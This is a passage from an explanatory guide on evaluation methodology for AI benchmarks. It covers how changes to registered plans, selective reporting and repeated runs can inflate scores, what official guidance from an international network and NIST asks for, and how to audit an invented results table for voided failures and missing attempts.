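### When the plan changes

Unforeseen problems are common, and an evaluator who changes the plan because of one hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. It matters what they had seen when they made the change, and whether readers can find out what result the original plan would have given.

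Lencevicius approved a replacement run after seeing the earlier run's error and score. One memory method in his study asks the model to summarise old turns when the history gets too long. On one game, the first run with this method ended in an error, and so did the rerun that his rules allowed. The model had spent its whole allowance of 8,192 tokens on reasoning and returned empty summaries. Before the error, the rerun had cleared five of the game's six levels and scored 71.43 out of 100, and under the registered rules that score counted. Lencevicius then raised the token allowance and granted one more run, which cleared three levels and scored 18.06.

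This single replacement changed one of the study's main estimates. Lencevicius estimated how much of the gap between two standard memory methods comes from sending the model's earlier reasoning back to it. The share is 57% with the replacement and 35% without it. His registered prediction that it would be at least half holds only if the replacement is included.

The technical reason for the change was sound, and the maintainers of the benchmark software later removed the same token limit because of the same failure. Lencevicius also reports both figures and explains the order of events. But the 35% follows from the registered rules, so it should have been the main result, with 57% as the alternative. The change also didn't apply equally, because three of the eight counted runs of the two affected methods kept the old allowance. Chance alone can also move scores this much, as two runs of another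 method on the same game scored 58.17 and 18.11.

Ding and colleagues tested whether grading programs that had no internet access would reject solutions that the normal grader had accepted. As a control, they also ran each task's reference solution, which is known to be correct. When they extended the study to 63 more tasks, the registered rule required the reference solution to pass all three of its ordinary runs on every task that counted. On one task it failed once, because the software under test sometimes crashed. They kept to the rule, which meant giving up their result.

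Ding and colleagues neither dropped the task nor repeated the run, and they reported the extension as inconclusive. They had predicted that no task would have a rejected solution, but two of the 59 eligible tasks did, including the one with the failed control. Dropping that task would have left one such task among 58. Because the crash was intermittent, the control would probably have passed if repeated, and the extension would then have looked conclusive. Because they kept to the rule, 3,237 runs produced no firm conclusion. For future studies, they suggest a registered check that runs each reference solution several times beforehand and excludes tasks that crash.

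Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, studied how an error by one agent affects the agents that continue its work. They disclosed that when they fixed their plan, they already had the main accuracy figures for all four models but hadn't yet run any significance tests, so they "do not call it pre-registered". A plan fixed at that stage prevents researchers from trying several tests and keeping the one with the best p-value. It can't protect choices that the visible results might already have influenced, such as thresholds or which models to include, and the paper lists these choices. Even so, it repeatedly calls its tests "registered", including in the abstract, which could mislead someone who reads no further.

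A study can also include analyses planned at different times, provided that each is labelled. In *Visible but Not Avoided*, Chen, Chen and Vong (2026) test whether models propose ideas again after learning that those ideas failed. They state which measures they registered before the first experiments and which afterwards, and mark later comparisons as post hoc. Explicitly instructing models not to repeat the ideas seemed to reduce repetition by a further 5 percentage points, but the corrected p-value was 0.054, slightly above the usual threshold. They report that this result didn't pass the registered test.

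### What registration can't stop

An evaluator can run the whole evaluation in secret before registering it. If they then report the best secret run as the registered one, the score includes all of that run's luck. New attempts under the registered plan avoid this, but they still benefit from any prompt tuning or choice of favourable tasks during the secret runs. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to declare that data collection hasn't begun and to disclose their pilot work. Someone can still lie, but a false declaration is more serious than not mentioning earlier runs.

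An evaluator can also register the same evaluation five times and publish only the best result. Each registration has a genuine date, but the score is as inflated as any other best of five. Readers can detect this in a public registry if they can look up everything a team has registered. Published hashes are less helpful, because readers can't tell what the unexplained ones refer to.

A vague validity rule leaves an evaluator almost as much freedom as no rule. For example, "We will exclude attempts with technical problems" allows an evaluator to void any failure with a strange message in its log. Registering the program that applies the rule remedies this, because others can then run it on the published logs and compare its verdicts with the reported ones.

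Even after registering an evaluation, a company that wants a high score can choose not to publish the result if it is low. Some scientific journals offer Registered Reports, in which they agree to publish a study before anyone knows the results. This works for research papers, but a company preparing to release a product doesn't have to use it.

An outside evaluator has less to gain from the result than the developer does. For example, in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data the developers can't see (MeriTalk, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*). Developers submit their models, and NIST scores them all with the same measures, starting with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Keeping the data secret stops developers from rehearsing on the tasks, but the evaluator's own staff could still repeat a run that looks wrong, so outside evaluators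 need an attempt-count policy too.

The model provider's records can reveal attempts missing from the log. If the log lists 646 attempts but the provider recorded enough requests for 2,000, the log is incomplete. Invoices can serve the same purpose. Lencevicius published a cost ledger totaling $750.11, which gives readers a rough check. An invoice from the provider would be stronger evidence than the evaluator's own ledger. These records don't cover a second account or a model running on the evaluator's own machines. They are also of little use when a developer tests its own model, because the developer controls the records.

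### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers repeated trials and record-keeping, but lets evaluators decide much of their policy on the number of attempts. The most relevant document is *Best Practice*, published in 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. *Best Practice* is for independent evaluators who run existing automated tests. Agent evaluations are formally outside its scope, although the network notes that many of the practices also apply to them.

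The network advises evaluators to run several trials per test question, balance the number against the budget and document the choice. They should also state how they combine the results. It further advises them to keep complete logs and record the model version, provider, code version and all settings. They should label each log as a debugging, development or final run, which makes it harder to reclassify a disappointing final run as a test of the set-up.

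When an error occurs, evaluators should document it, consider whether to repeat the affected part of the evaluation, and record what they did. The network doesn't limit how often they may repeat that part or how many attempts they may make in total. It also doesn't require them to decide whether an attempt is valid before seeing its score.

Its advice to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and unusual outputs, is sensible for debugging but could bias a validity check. A fair check requires reading the transcripts of successful runs just as closely.

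The glossary describes preregistration as best practice, but the step-by-step instructions don't include it. The definition involves documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments before work with the model begins. It doesn't mention an outside registry or a date that others can check, so an approved internal document would satisfy it.

The network based its guidance partly on a US document, NIST AI 800-2, and refers readers to it for more detail on trials, scoring and code. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST calls the practices preliminary and voluntary, so they don't oblige anyone to limit replacements or publish every attempt. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments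 on a further draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### Auditing a results table

A reader can use simple arithmetic to catch some problems. In this invented example, the company that makes model C ran the evaluation registered above and published the following results. Its attempt log ends at number 650.

| Model | Launches | Valid | Invalid | Successes | Reported pass@1 | Incomplete cells | Most launches in a cell |
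|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 206 | 200 | 6 | 112 | 56.0% | 0 | 6 |
| B | 209 | 199 | 10 | 111 | 55.8% | 1 | 7 |
| C | 231 | 200 | 31 | 120 | 60.0% | 0 | 8 |

In each row, the valid and invalid attempts add up to the number of launches. But the three rows total 646 launches, and the log has 650 numbers. The other four may be numbers that the software reserved but never used, or attempts that somebody left out. The company should be able to show which cells these four numbers belong to and what happened to them.

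Each model has 40 cells and a target of five valid attempts per cell, so its first 200 launches were planned and the rest were replacements. Models A, B and C therefore had 6, 9 and 31 replacements. Model B had ten invalid attempts but only nine replacements, which is consistent with its one incomplete cell. That cell must have had seven attempts, including two replacements, of which four were valid and three were invalid.

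Model C had 31 of the 47 invalid attempts, but would have had about 17 if every launch had been equally likely to be invalid. If faults were also independent, the chance of it having that many would be less than 1 in 10,000. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an afternoon when model C's server was down. The times and error codes in the log would show whether that happened. If the 31 attempts are scattered over several days and most have vague reasons, the company has probably been quicker to void its own model's failures than those of other models.

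Model C also has a cell with eight launches, one more than the limit. Since model C has no incomplete cells, that cell must have had three invalid attempts and five valid ones. It should have closed after seven launches with four valid results. Removing the eighth result would change model C's score by at most 0.5 percentage points. The breach matters more because it suggests the software wasn't enforcing the limit, so readers have reason to check the other cells.

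Readers can check whether the invalid attempts could affect the ranking by counting them all as failures, which means dividing successes by launches. Model A then scores 54.4%, model B 53.1% and model C 51.9%, so model C drops from first place to last. This test is harsh, because some of the 31 faults were probably real, but it shows that the ranking depends on how they are counted.

Model C leads model A by only 4 points, which would be weak evidence that it is better even if the records were perfect. With the within-task variance of 0.10 from the earlier examples, the difference between two models' scores on these 40 tasks has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Before relying on the lead, the reader should ask for the log entries behind the 31 invalid attempts and the four missing numbers.
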